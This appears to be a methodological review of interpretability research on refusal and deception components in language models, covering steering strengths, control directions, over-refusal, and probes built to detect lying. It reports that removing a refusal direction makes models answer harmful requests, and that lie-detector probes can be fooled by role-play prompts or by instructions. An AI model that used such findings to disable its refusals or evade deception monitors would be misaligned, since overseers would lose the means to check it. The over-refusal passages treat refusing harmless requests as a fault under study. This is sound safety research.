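Many studies instead add a raw multiple of a difference-in-means vector, whose length varies from model to model. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues found that this vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the residual stream, with no clear relation to model size. The same raw coefficient therefore produces a relative shift more than twice as large in one model as in another. Differences between model families can be far larger. Sadeghi and Becker report an average variance within each set of examples of about 0.01 per dimension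 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. Adding 5 along a typical dimension would shift the activation by about 50 standard deviations in the Llama model and less than a tenth of one in the Gemma model.

Norm matching makes the sizes of the pushes comparable, but two models may still react differently to the same c, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Sadeghi and Becker used a c of 0.1 to set the reference level for two of their models but only 0.01 for Gemma. It therefore helps to report the side effect as well as c. For the side effect, Sadeghi and Becker used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities on neutral text move from their original values.

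### Dose-response curves

Testing at a single steering strength can give the wrong answer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how increasing the strength should affect a simplified transformer. Most words become more likely and then less likely again, and words outside the target concept peak earlier than words within it. The total probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve. Tests on eleven language models supported these predictions.

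The experimenter should therefore try several steering strengths, including negative ones, and plot the results. The table gives an invented example for a component labelled "refusal", tested on requests that the model refuses 40% of the time without steering.

| Strength c | Refusals, chosen direction | Refusals, average of 20 random directions | Fluent answers, chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|
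| 0 | 40% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 41% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 44% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 55% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 35% | 10% |

At c = 0.1, the chosen direction adds 35 percentage points to the refusal rate and random directions add 4, so about 31 points are specific to the chosen direction. An experimenter who tested only c = 0.4 would see fewer refusals because the output has become incoherent, and might wrongly conclude that the component opposes refusal. The experimenter also has to choose the strength on one set of requests and test it on another.

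### Random-direction and off-target controls

Steering a model along a random direction can also change its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, this raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the increase was specific to the "unknown" direction.

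Steering towards "unknown" also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of wrong answers to questions that the models could sometimes answer correctly. In this case, though, steering in a random direction as a control corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so there is little reason to think that the "unknown" direction helped the models recall facts.

One random direction is not enough to show how much the effects of random directions vary. If the chosen direction were no better than random, it would still beat all of 20 random ones with a probability of 1 in 21, or about 5%. Random directions are also fairly easy to beat, because a model may hardly use most of them. Directions for unrelated concepts are a harder test. Wu and colleagues required the direction for Paris to make Paris-related words more likely relative to Tokyo-related words, the direction for Tokyo to do the opposite, and random directions to do neither.

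Off-target tests measure behaviour that the component should not affect. For a refusal component, this includes responses to harmless requests, factual questions and ordinary conversation. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes how steering can reduce fluency and general ability, and how vectors meant for other purposes can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Even a specific effect may be indirect. For example, steering along a harm direction might increase refusals by making the model represent harmless requests as harmful.

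### The steering results of Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues applied most of these controls to 24 concepts, including cities, people and animals. When they clamped the most selective single neuron for a concept, the output got worse but the concept did not appear. Adding a direction built from the whole residual stream did produce the concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the Paris direction at strength c = 0.2 put the Eiffel Tower into a fluent story about a woman drinking coffee. At c = 0.35, the model only repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". The concept-specific effect rose and then fell as strength increased. The single neuron may still contribute to the concept, but it wasn't sufficient on its own.

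The audit also shows that measurement choices can create a trend. Steering seemed to work better as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters when it was measured with raw steering units, a fixed layer and strength, and a score based only on the first token of the target word. Correcting any one of these choices removed the trend. With norm-matched steering, and with the layer and strength chosen on other concepts, the effect changed by +0.31 per doubling in size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). This interval doesn't rule out moderate growth. Wu and colleagues estimate that excluding a trend of about 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

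Using a fixed layer and strength could have led to the opposite conclusion. With norm-matched steering two thirds of the way through each model at c = 1, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed all the controls, from the smallest model to the largest. Choosing the layer and strength using other concepts raised these shares to 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. The best layer was about 80% of the way through every model.

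### Selectivity and importance in image classifiers

The best-known evidence against relying on selectivity comes from older image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity. This index compares a unit's average response to its preferred class, such as cats, with its average response to all other classes, and has the same form as the orientation index for V1 neurons. Many highly selective units could be removed with little effect. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a network that recognised handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, mostly because of the early layers.

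Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed selectivity during training in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding a reward or penalty for it. In one network, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, while strongly encouraging selectivity cut accuracy to about 25%. They also checked that the network had not moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

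Overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a specialised unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but found that it can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes. Measuring the specific behaviour and off-target behaviour separately addresses this part of the objection. However, Leavitt and Morcos note that the class whose accuracy fell was not always the one the unit responded to most strongly.

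The training experiments are harder to apply to an audit because they show that a network can learn to do without selective units. A finished network that has such units may still use them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class-selective units matter for learning early in training. Both Morcos studies also tested selectivity for whole classes in image classifiers, so neither settles the question for refusal or deception in language models.

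Estimates of single-neuron importance may also be too noisy to correlate strongly with selectivity. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) estimated how much neurons matter for reasoning on two separate halves of a dataset. The two rankings correlated at 0.059 for single neurons and 0.78 for groups of about 100. With a reliability of 0.059, even a perfect measure of selectivity could correlate with importance at most at about √0.059 ≈ 0.24. It is unclear whether the same problem affected the image classifiers.

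### Newer evidence from language models

Groups of responsive neurons affect behaviour in language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon in seven models. Performance on grammar tests fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when a random 1% was ablated. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that units linked to reasoning about other minds generally play a causal role in how 20 models understand implied meaning. Its control group was the least active units, which is a weak comparison because ablating units that are barely active should change little anyway.

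Ablation can also damage some abilities more than others. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task in six models, then tested the models on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks of the same kind, such as two kinds of social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks of other kinds. But Han and colleagues chose the neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by their tuning, so the result shows that neurons specialise but doesn't show that a tuning curve would find the important ones.

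Wu and colleagues ablated neurons for Chinese and English, and the results depended on how they ranked the neurons. When they ranked them by estimated effect, ablating "English" neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only 5 of 17 models. They also ranked neurons by activity in nine of those models, and with that ranking it did so in 7 of the 9.

Other studies have tested whether well-separated activations predict successful steering, and their results seem to conflict. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) compared 38 datasets in six models. It divided the squared distance between the average activations for two sets of answers by the total variance within the sets. This ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the models' multiple-choice answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors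 in Language Models* (2026) found a similar relationship using d-prime. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation, but it measured the separation apparently without dividing by the spread.

This is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker, who compared different directions for the same concept. A clear separation may show that the researcher has estimated a concept's direction well, which makes steering more likely to work. Even so, the direction that detects the concept best is not the one that steers best. Separation also does not predict which individual prompts steering will change. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, the correlation between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on that case was −0.002.

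### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience's methods to a chip that engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early Atari console as it started up three games, and recorded all 3,510 transistors. A few transistors had strong tuning curves for the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of the examples had a direct role in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording suggest that the tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

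Ablation and steering can expose this kind of false label, but Jonas and Kording showed that ablation can also mislead. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so an experimenter might wrongly label one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that only one game happened to need during the test.

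Off-target tests help if they cover enough different behaviour. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study used three video games, which is too few, and they recommend tasks that isolate one operation. Similarly, an experimenter who finds that ablating a "deception" component stops a model from lying should check whether the model can still write fiction, imagine another person's beliefs and give a deliberately wrong answer on request. If it can't, the component may do something more general that lying requires.

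*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends another control, comparing results with those from a randomised network, as Heap and colleagues did to check automatic labels. This control would not have caught the error about the Donkey Kong transistor, because removing the transistor had a real effect and only the label was wrong. The paper also describes identifiability, the problem that several explanations can fit the same results, as a deeper issue than such false findings.

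### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and that this is only sometimes harmful. One precaution is to limit the intervention's strength. If a component's projection runs from 0 to 6 on real prompts and |h| is 100, a push of size c|h| from 0 stays within that range up to c = 0.06. Even then, the combination of all the activation's coordinates may be unnatural.

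Staying in range does not solve a problem that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) identified. Consider a network with three units, where x is the input:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output depends on x only through h₃. h₁ tracks x but has no effect on the output, while h₂ never varies, although the output would change if it did. Suppose an experimenter records the activity along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ when x = 1, then copies it into a run where x = 0. This sets both h₁ and h₂ to 0.5 and raises the output by 1, the same effect as copying h₃. Ablating the direction when x = 1 sets h₂ to −0.5 and lowers the output by 1. The direction therefore tracks x perfectly and seems both necessary and sufficient, even though the network never uses it.

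Something similar happens in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a case where intervening on a direction in an MLP layer reduced a model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, although replacing the whole layer's activity changed it by only 8%. An effect larger than the whole layer's is a warning sign, but this check would miss the problem in the three-unit example, where the direction's effect equals the effect of replacing all three units. A better test removes the part of the direction that cannot influence the output and repeats the intervention. In the example, this leaves only h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing.

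## What refusal components respond to

Most research on refusal components starts from a single direction in the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

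This shows that the direction affects refusal, but not what kind of input activates it. The harmful prompts in such a comparison usually differ from the harmless ones in three ways at once: they ask for something harmful, they mention alarming topics, and the model declines them. The table shows prompts that have some of these properties without the others, and how active a component should be on each prompt if it responds to only one property.

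| Test prompt | Tracks harm | Tracks topic | Tracks declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless question about poisons that the model answers | Low | High | Low |
| A harmless question about poisons that the model wrongly refuses | Low | High | High |
| A harmful request without alarming words that the model answers | High | Low | Low |
| A request to phone a restaurant, which the model declines because it can't make calls | Low | Low | High |

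### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Tripwire*, used two of these mismatches: harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds a few markers after the instruction.

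Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last instruction token, these grouped by harmfulness, so the accepted harmful instructions lay closer to other harmful instructions and the refused harmless ones to other harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them. An experimenter who reads a "refusal" component at the earlier token may therefore be measuring whether the instruction is harmful rather than whether the model will refuse it.

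The team calculated a harm direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusal rates could not distinguish the two. The team then followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction such as making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

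The cake example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a refusal direction might also promote words like "No". The harmful instructions are more informative. The model normally answered "Certainly" for these, but Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which would mean that making a bomb could not cause harm. A direction that made requests seem more harmful should have had the opposite effect.

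A reader of the team's LessWrong post, also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the direction seems to elicit refusal words directly, which may be shallower than a decision to decline. An experimenter could test this by having the model answer "A" or "B", neither of which resembles a refusal, and swapping what the letters mean on half of the trials.

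A component's projection at the last instruction token can also depend on which token that is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the token ending the instruction explained the harm-direction projections in 71 of 75 training runs. If most harmful prompts end in a full stop and most harmless ones in a question mark, the component may appear to track harm when it tracks punctuation. The simplest solution is to end every prompt with the same token. Otherwise, the experimenter can subtract the average projection for each ending before plotting the curve.

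### Harm or broader moral content?

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended the comparison to four open models. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the harm direction separated harmful from harmless requests with a d-prime of 5.01, which corresponds to about 99.4% correct classification if the responses are roughly normal. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction at a later token was 0.16.

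Other token positions in GPT-OSS gave very different cosines between the harm and refusal directions. When both directions were taken from the last instruction token, the cosine was 0.977 after rescaling each dimension by its spread. Reblitz-Richardson considers that value nearly tautological because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts. Within the model's written reasoning, the rescaled cosine was 0.49. A claim that harm and refusal are "separate" in GPT-OSS therefore needs to specify the token positions.

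Low cosines also have to be compared with a baseline. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.02. But at the token just before the answer, activations in the four models varied along the equivalent of only 9 to 15 dimensions. In 15 dimensions, the typical cosine is 1/√15 ≈ 0.26, so a value of 0.1 would be unremarkable.

To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests with opposite outcomes and copied part of the activation from one request into the run on the other. The measure was

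transfer = change in the refusal projection from copying part of the activation / change from copying all of it

The part could be the harm direction alone or a broader set of directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. The comparison was the same calculation for a moral-judgement direction, which separates approving from disapproving answers.

| Model | Refusal, harm direction only | Refusal, broad moral directions | Moral judgement, broad moral directions |
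|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In OLMo, going from 3 moral directions to 16 raised the transfer for moral judgement from 0.46 to 0.66 but did not raise it for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harm and not on moral content more broadly. In Llama, the larger set affected refusal as much as moral judgement. Qwen fell in between, and 19 pairs of requests were too few to show which pattern it follows. GPT-OSS was not tested this way, so its classification as a model whose refusals depend on harm is based on cosine similarities.

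The OLMo result is less conclusive than it looks from the contrast in the table. The harm direction accounted for only a third of the effect on refusal, so most of what distinguished the paired requests is still unidentified. With 42 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for one measure of the gap between judgement and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39. OLMo also refused only about 17% of requests at the highest of five levels of harmful intent, so the finding is more about an internal projection than about actual refusals.

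Steering by adding the harm direction reversed 33% of a larger Qwen model's answers to the question about harm, and 23% of Llama's. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with norm-matched steering and a random direction as a control, the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed them towards "safe". This study's causal evidence for the harm direction therefore comes only from Qwen.

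### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are impossible, unclear or addressed to them as if they were human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosines between directions for different categories were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of at least 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences.

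For ten of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average for the same pool of harmless prompts. This makes the directions look more alike and can by itself produce a cosine of about 0.5. If the averages for two categories and the harmless pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the lines from the harmless average to the other two meet at 60 degrees. The cosine is then exactly 0.5, even if the categories have nothing in common. Comparing each category with its own matched harmless prompts, such as unclear questions with clear versions of them, would largely avoid this problem.

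The steering results are better evidence that the directions have something in common. Adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and Joad and colleagues describe the trade-off between the two as nearly identical across directions. At the highest steering strength, every direction made Gemma refuse more than 90% of both kinds of request, which left little room for the directions to differ. At a lower strength, refusal rates ranged from 91% to 99% for harmful requests and from 38% to 82% for harmless ones. The directions therefore differ in how much refusal they cause at a given strength, although adding a weaker direction at a higher strength gives much the same result.

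The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made the model cite its limitations in every refusal, even when the request was harmful. The direction for incomplete requests made it call the request unclear in 76% of responses. The effect was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason under the "human" direction, at 48%. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar pattern with two directions, one for requests the model lacks the knowledge to answer and one for unsafe requests. Both generally raised refusal rates and changed the stated reason.

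Joad and colleagues explain this with a core of SAE features shared by all categories, plus others for particular topics or styles. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features whose response rates rose most from answered harmless prompts to refused prompts. Between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. But an SAE activates few features at a time, so many of these may have had tiny or zero differences, and tied features could appear on every list because of how the software sorts ties. More convincingly, steering with only the top ten features for a category reproduced the general increase in refusals, while random features had much weaker effects.

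The labels of the shared features are less reliable. A language model labelled feature 7137 as requests with missing input when given examples from all the datasets, but as malware and doxxing requests when given only examples about crime. Joad and colleagues take this to mean that the feature responds to different things in different contexts. It could equally be the interpretability illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where the same coordinate seemed to need a different label for each dataset.

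### A dose-response curve for refusal wording

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), a study of how a model phrases its refusals, is the closest published case to a tuning curve for refusal. Khindkar and Povarova asked Gemma-2-9B-IT to reveal its hidden instructions, and it normally declined by talking about itself as a language model. They then added a harmful-content direction, the difference in means between harmful and neutral prompts, at four strengths. A strength of 1 equals the average gap between the two sets of prompts along that direction.

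The reverse experiment added a direction for questions about the model itself to harmful prompts. The table shows how many phrases of the relevant kind appeared per 100 tokens.

| Strength | Harm phrases, in answers about hidden instructions | AI phrases, in answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 7.11 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 10.37 | 2.75 |
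| Random directions | 1.13–2.16 | 0.22 |

The rate of harm phrases rose at every step, while the model still refused more than 80% of the time in fluent text. Half of the ten prompts produced no harm phrases without steering, but all ten produced at least 3.8 per 100 tokens at a strength of 2, so the result did not depend on a few extreme answers. Much of the increase occurred by a strength of 1, which is about as large as the difference between real harmful and neutral prompts.

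Khindkar and Povarova also tested Gemma-2-2B-IT, where the rate rose from 1.72 to 6.37 at a strength of 1 and then fell. Most of the other settings they tried in this smaller model had little effect or produced broken text.

The paper describes the asymmetry between the two directions as about tenfold and suggests that the harm direction carries refusal vocabulary, while the other mainly detects the category of the prompt. In the table, however, harm phrases rose by 7.8 per 100 tokens and AI phrases by 2.5, a ratio of about three. The two counts also used different lists of phrases, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. In a separate test on 50 ordinary questions, activating SAE features for the two categories caused similar numbers of refusals, eight and seven. One refusal described learning Spanish as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

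The list of harm phrases included "I cannot provide", a stock refusal that doesn't necessarily mention harm. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a switch to more formulaic refusals. Counting the stock phrases separately from words like "dangerous" and "illegal" would show how much of the increase comes from that switch.

The experimenters varied the added activity rather than the prompts, so they measured a dose-response curve, not a tuning curve. The two curves can have different shapes. For example, adding activity along a direction could change the wording of refusals in proportion to the dose, even if the direction's own activity jumps abruptly as prompts become more harmful.

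### Over-refusal and the width of the curve

Harmless requests that look harmful are the most direct test of a refusal component's selectivity. Refusing them is called *over-refusal*, and it suggests that the component's tuning curve is too wide. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers a clue to the cause. The researchers extracted the harmless parts of harmful training prompts, such as ordinary events and ways of asking for help, and found that models often refused these parts even when they appeared alone. Refusals decreased as the researchers rephrased the parts, over three levels, to be less like the originals. These results form a tuning curve for behaviour, with similarity to the training prompts on the horizontal axis.

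*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) traced refusals in Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters partly to single words. But *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which varied harm and alarming wording independently in prompts to a small Qwen model, found that refusal depended mostly on harm. It attributed an earlier finding of low cosine similarity between harm and refusal to over-refusals in the prompt set.

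Standard behavioural tests are less useful for current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten public test suites and found the classic over-refusal suites close to saturated. A model that answers every prompt in a suite could still have a refusal component with a wide tuning curve. Suppose the component averages 0 on ordinary prompts, 4 on harmless lookalikes and 10 on harmful requests, and the model refuses above 8. If responses to the lookalikes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, the model will refuse fewer than 1% of them, although their average response is 40% of the harmful one. Recording the projection reveals this width, which refusal rates would miss.

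It is less clear that over-refusal comes from the edge of the same curve. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct legitimate tasks with sensitive content, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" They calculated an over-refusal direction by subtracting the average for answered harmless prompts from the average for refused ones. Its cosine similarity with the ordinary refusal direction was 0.41, and it varied from task to task. Ablating the ordinary direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones.

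The evidence for task-specific directions is thin, because all 48 over-refusals came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. Maskey and colleagues also trained a probe that distinguished over-refusals from correct refusals almost perfectly from the first layer, but they suspect that it used differences between the source datasets.

Joad and colleagues also compared the ordinary refusal direction with over-refusal directions in Gemma and got a cosine of only about 0.10. Noise explains little of the low value, since repeated estimates agreed at 0.77 for over-refusal and 0.92 for ordinary refusal, and correcting for this gives 0.10/√(0.77 × 0.92) = 0.12. The choice of prompts explains more. The average cosine rose to 0.39 when they recalculated the ordinary refusal direction from XSTest, a test set that pairs harmful requests with harmless lookalikes.

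Even a cosine of 0.10 would not prove that over-refusal has a separate cause. Suppose the model refuses when the refusal projection exceeds 6, and that refused lookalikes average 6.5 and answered ones 5.5. The two groups differ by only 1 along the refusal direction. If they also differ by 10 along a perpendicular topic direction, the cosine is 1/√(1² + 10²) = 0.10, although the refusal direction alone determines which prompts the model refuses. A more informative test is to project each lookalike onto the refusal direction and check whether the value predicts refusal within a single topic.

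*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports projections of this kind for safety tests more generally. Measured in standard deviations of the projections for 10,000 benign prompts, refusal projections were 2.5 to 3.1 for requests the model answered and 6.3 to 8.3 for requests it refused. In one condition, 94% of refused requests and 27% of answered ones exceeded a threshold that 1% of benign prompts exceeded. The refused requests may have been more harmful, but the projection also changed by 5.0 standard deviations for 284 requests that the model refused in one condition and answered in another.

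The harm projection followed the same pattern, which fits poorly with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that accepted harmful instructions still look harmful at the earlier token. One possible explanation is that models accept some harmful requests because they fail to detect the harm, and accept others despite detecting it. If a test set contained mostly the first kind, harm and refusal would look like one signal.

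### Why the studies disagree

Some disagreements arise because researchers use "refusal direction" for different components. A forum post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, reports that the direction tracks grammar. It tested nine models on 20 sets of four sentences. Each set presented harmful and neutral content as both commands and statements; the commands included instructions to write a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle. The difference between commands and statements had an average effect size (partial η²) of 0.638, compared with 0.083 for content. In 77% of the sets, the neutral version scored higher than the harmful one.

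The post derived its direction from pairs of reply phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and averaged activations over all tokens, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions. The post's direction also ranked harmful prompts in nearly the same order in base models, which rarely refuse. In OLMo, by contrast, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.155 between the refusal direction of the finished chat model and that of its base model. The post therefore shows that a direction derived from refusal phrases can track grammar, but it provides little evidence about the direction Arditi and colleagues found.

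The post also tried a direction computed from 20 harmful-neutral pairs, all phrased as commands, and it still responded mainly to grammar. This direction was the first principal component of the differences within pairs, the axis along which those differences vary most. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average difference first, and that average is the part most likely to represent harm in general. A difference in means would have been a fairer test.

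The table sorts the main conflicts by their most likely source.

| Conflict | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Harm and refusal have a cosine of 0.16 or 0.98 in GPT-OSS | Component: the token at which the researcher calculates each direction |
| A refusal direction tracks harm or grammar | Component: instructions or reply phrases as the starting point |
| Refusal directions are similar across categories (Zhao and colleagues) or distinct (Joad and colleagues) | Prompts: kinds of harm only, or impossible and unclear requests as well |
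| Over-refusal and refusal have a cosine of 0.10 or about 0.4 | Prompts: general safety data or harmless lookalikes |
| Refusal depends on harm in OLMo and on broader moral content in Llama | Possibly a real difference between models |

The third conflict is also partly about harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, another forum report, likewise found that types of harm shared some structure but not a single direction. It also warns that superficial wording cues can make a harm direction look better on familiar data than on new data. A component may therefore generalise well across types of harm because it tracks refusal, while a component that tracks harm itself may need a separate curve for each type.

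Reblitz-Richardson used the same method at the same layer for OLMo and Llama, so neither the type of component nor the prompts obviously explains why the two models' results differ. The models have different training data, tokenizers and safety training, any of which could matter. Llama also refused nine out of ten requests at baseline, while OLMo refused few even at the top of the harm ladder. Comparing versions of one model with different safety training would help show whether training determines what refusal depends on.

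## What deception components respond to

When a model follows an instruction to lie, the prompt mentions lying, the model has received an order, and it states something false. It may also intend to mislead someone. A component that separates these lies from honest answers could be tracking any of these four things. For each one, the table gives a case where the other three are largely absent, and shows how active a component should be if it tracks only one of them.

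| Test case | Tracks text about lying | Tracks the instruction | Tracks false statements | Tracks intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model accurately summarises a novel about a con man | High | Low | Low | Low |
| The model gives the right answer despite an order to give the wrong one | Low | High | Low | Low |
| The experimenter writes a false answer into the model's turn | Low | Low | High | Low |
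| The model lists only the tests that passed, to hide one that failed | Low | Low | Low | High |

The experimenter can choose between any two explanations by comparing the two matching rows. For example, a component that tracks the instruction should respond to the disobeyed order but not to the false answer that the experimenter wrote, and one that tracks false statements should do the opposite. "False" here means contrary to what the model otherwise treats as true, since no component can respond to an error that the model doesn't represent as one. The last row is the hardest to produce because the experimenter has to know why the model left out the failed test.

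### Features that switch under instruction

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, looked for SAE features that change when a prompt tells the model to lie. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label factual statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. One told the model to be honest and assess the statement correctly, another told it to be dishonest and assess the statement incorrectly, and a neutral prompt gave neither instruction.

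At the last token before the answer, average SAE activations were almost the same under the truthful and neutral prompts (cosine similarity above 0.95). The deceptive prompt changed them much more, especially around layers 10 to 16 in Llama. At each layer, Long and colleagues picked the two features whose activations differed most between the truthful and deceptive prompts. One feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful prompt, and at layer 32 the pattern reversed.

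These features may track the instruction to deceive, or even its wording, rather than lying itself, because only the deceptive prompt contains "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". Claims on which a model disobeyed that prompt could help show whether a feature tracks the instruction or the lying. On a set of varied claims, Gemma was right 79% of the time under the truthful prompt and 43% under the deceptive one. If it had reversed every answer, it would have been right only 21% of the time, so it must have kept its honest answer on at least a fifth of the claims. On those claims, a feature that tracks the instruction would be as active as on the rest, while one that tracks lying would return to its level under the truthful prompt. The study also did not intervene on the features, so it doesn't show that they affect the answer.

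*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on a similar contrast in Gemma 2 9B. Each prompt told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the same factual statement followed both instructions. The paper concludes that its probes detect intent rather than specific content. Using identical statements rules out some explanations based on content, but the probes could have learned to detect the instruction instead of intent.

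### Truth, obedience and role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, wrote prompts that separate several of these explanations and used them to test earlier probes. In the first test, a system prompt made the model play one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and the user asked a factual question. The team compared the character's false answers with the true answers that the same model gave as an ordinary assistant. In Llama 3.3 70B, six of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

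Only the false answers followed a character prompt, so a probe could get these scores by recognising the prompt. The team therefore put both the true and false answers after the same character prompt. Scores fell from 0.90 to 0.33 for a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", and from 0.86 to 0.44 for one trained on honest and dishonest instructions. Scores below 0.5 mean the probe tended to rate the true answers as more deceptive than the false ones.

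Another test separated truthfulness from obedience. The prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probes compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly classified disobedience as lying. The remaining probe scored 0.96 on this test but 0 on one in which the character privately held a false belief.

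von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. They labelled the answers by whether they were true, so obedience could no longer stand in for honesty. In Llama, this probe scored 0.98 on both versions of the character test and 1.00 on the tests that set truth against other properties. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the team designed the training data to remove those confounds, but the character test was new to the probe.

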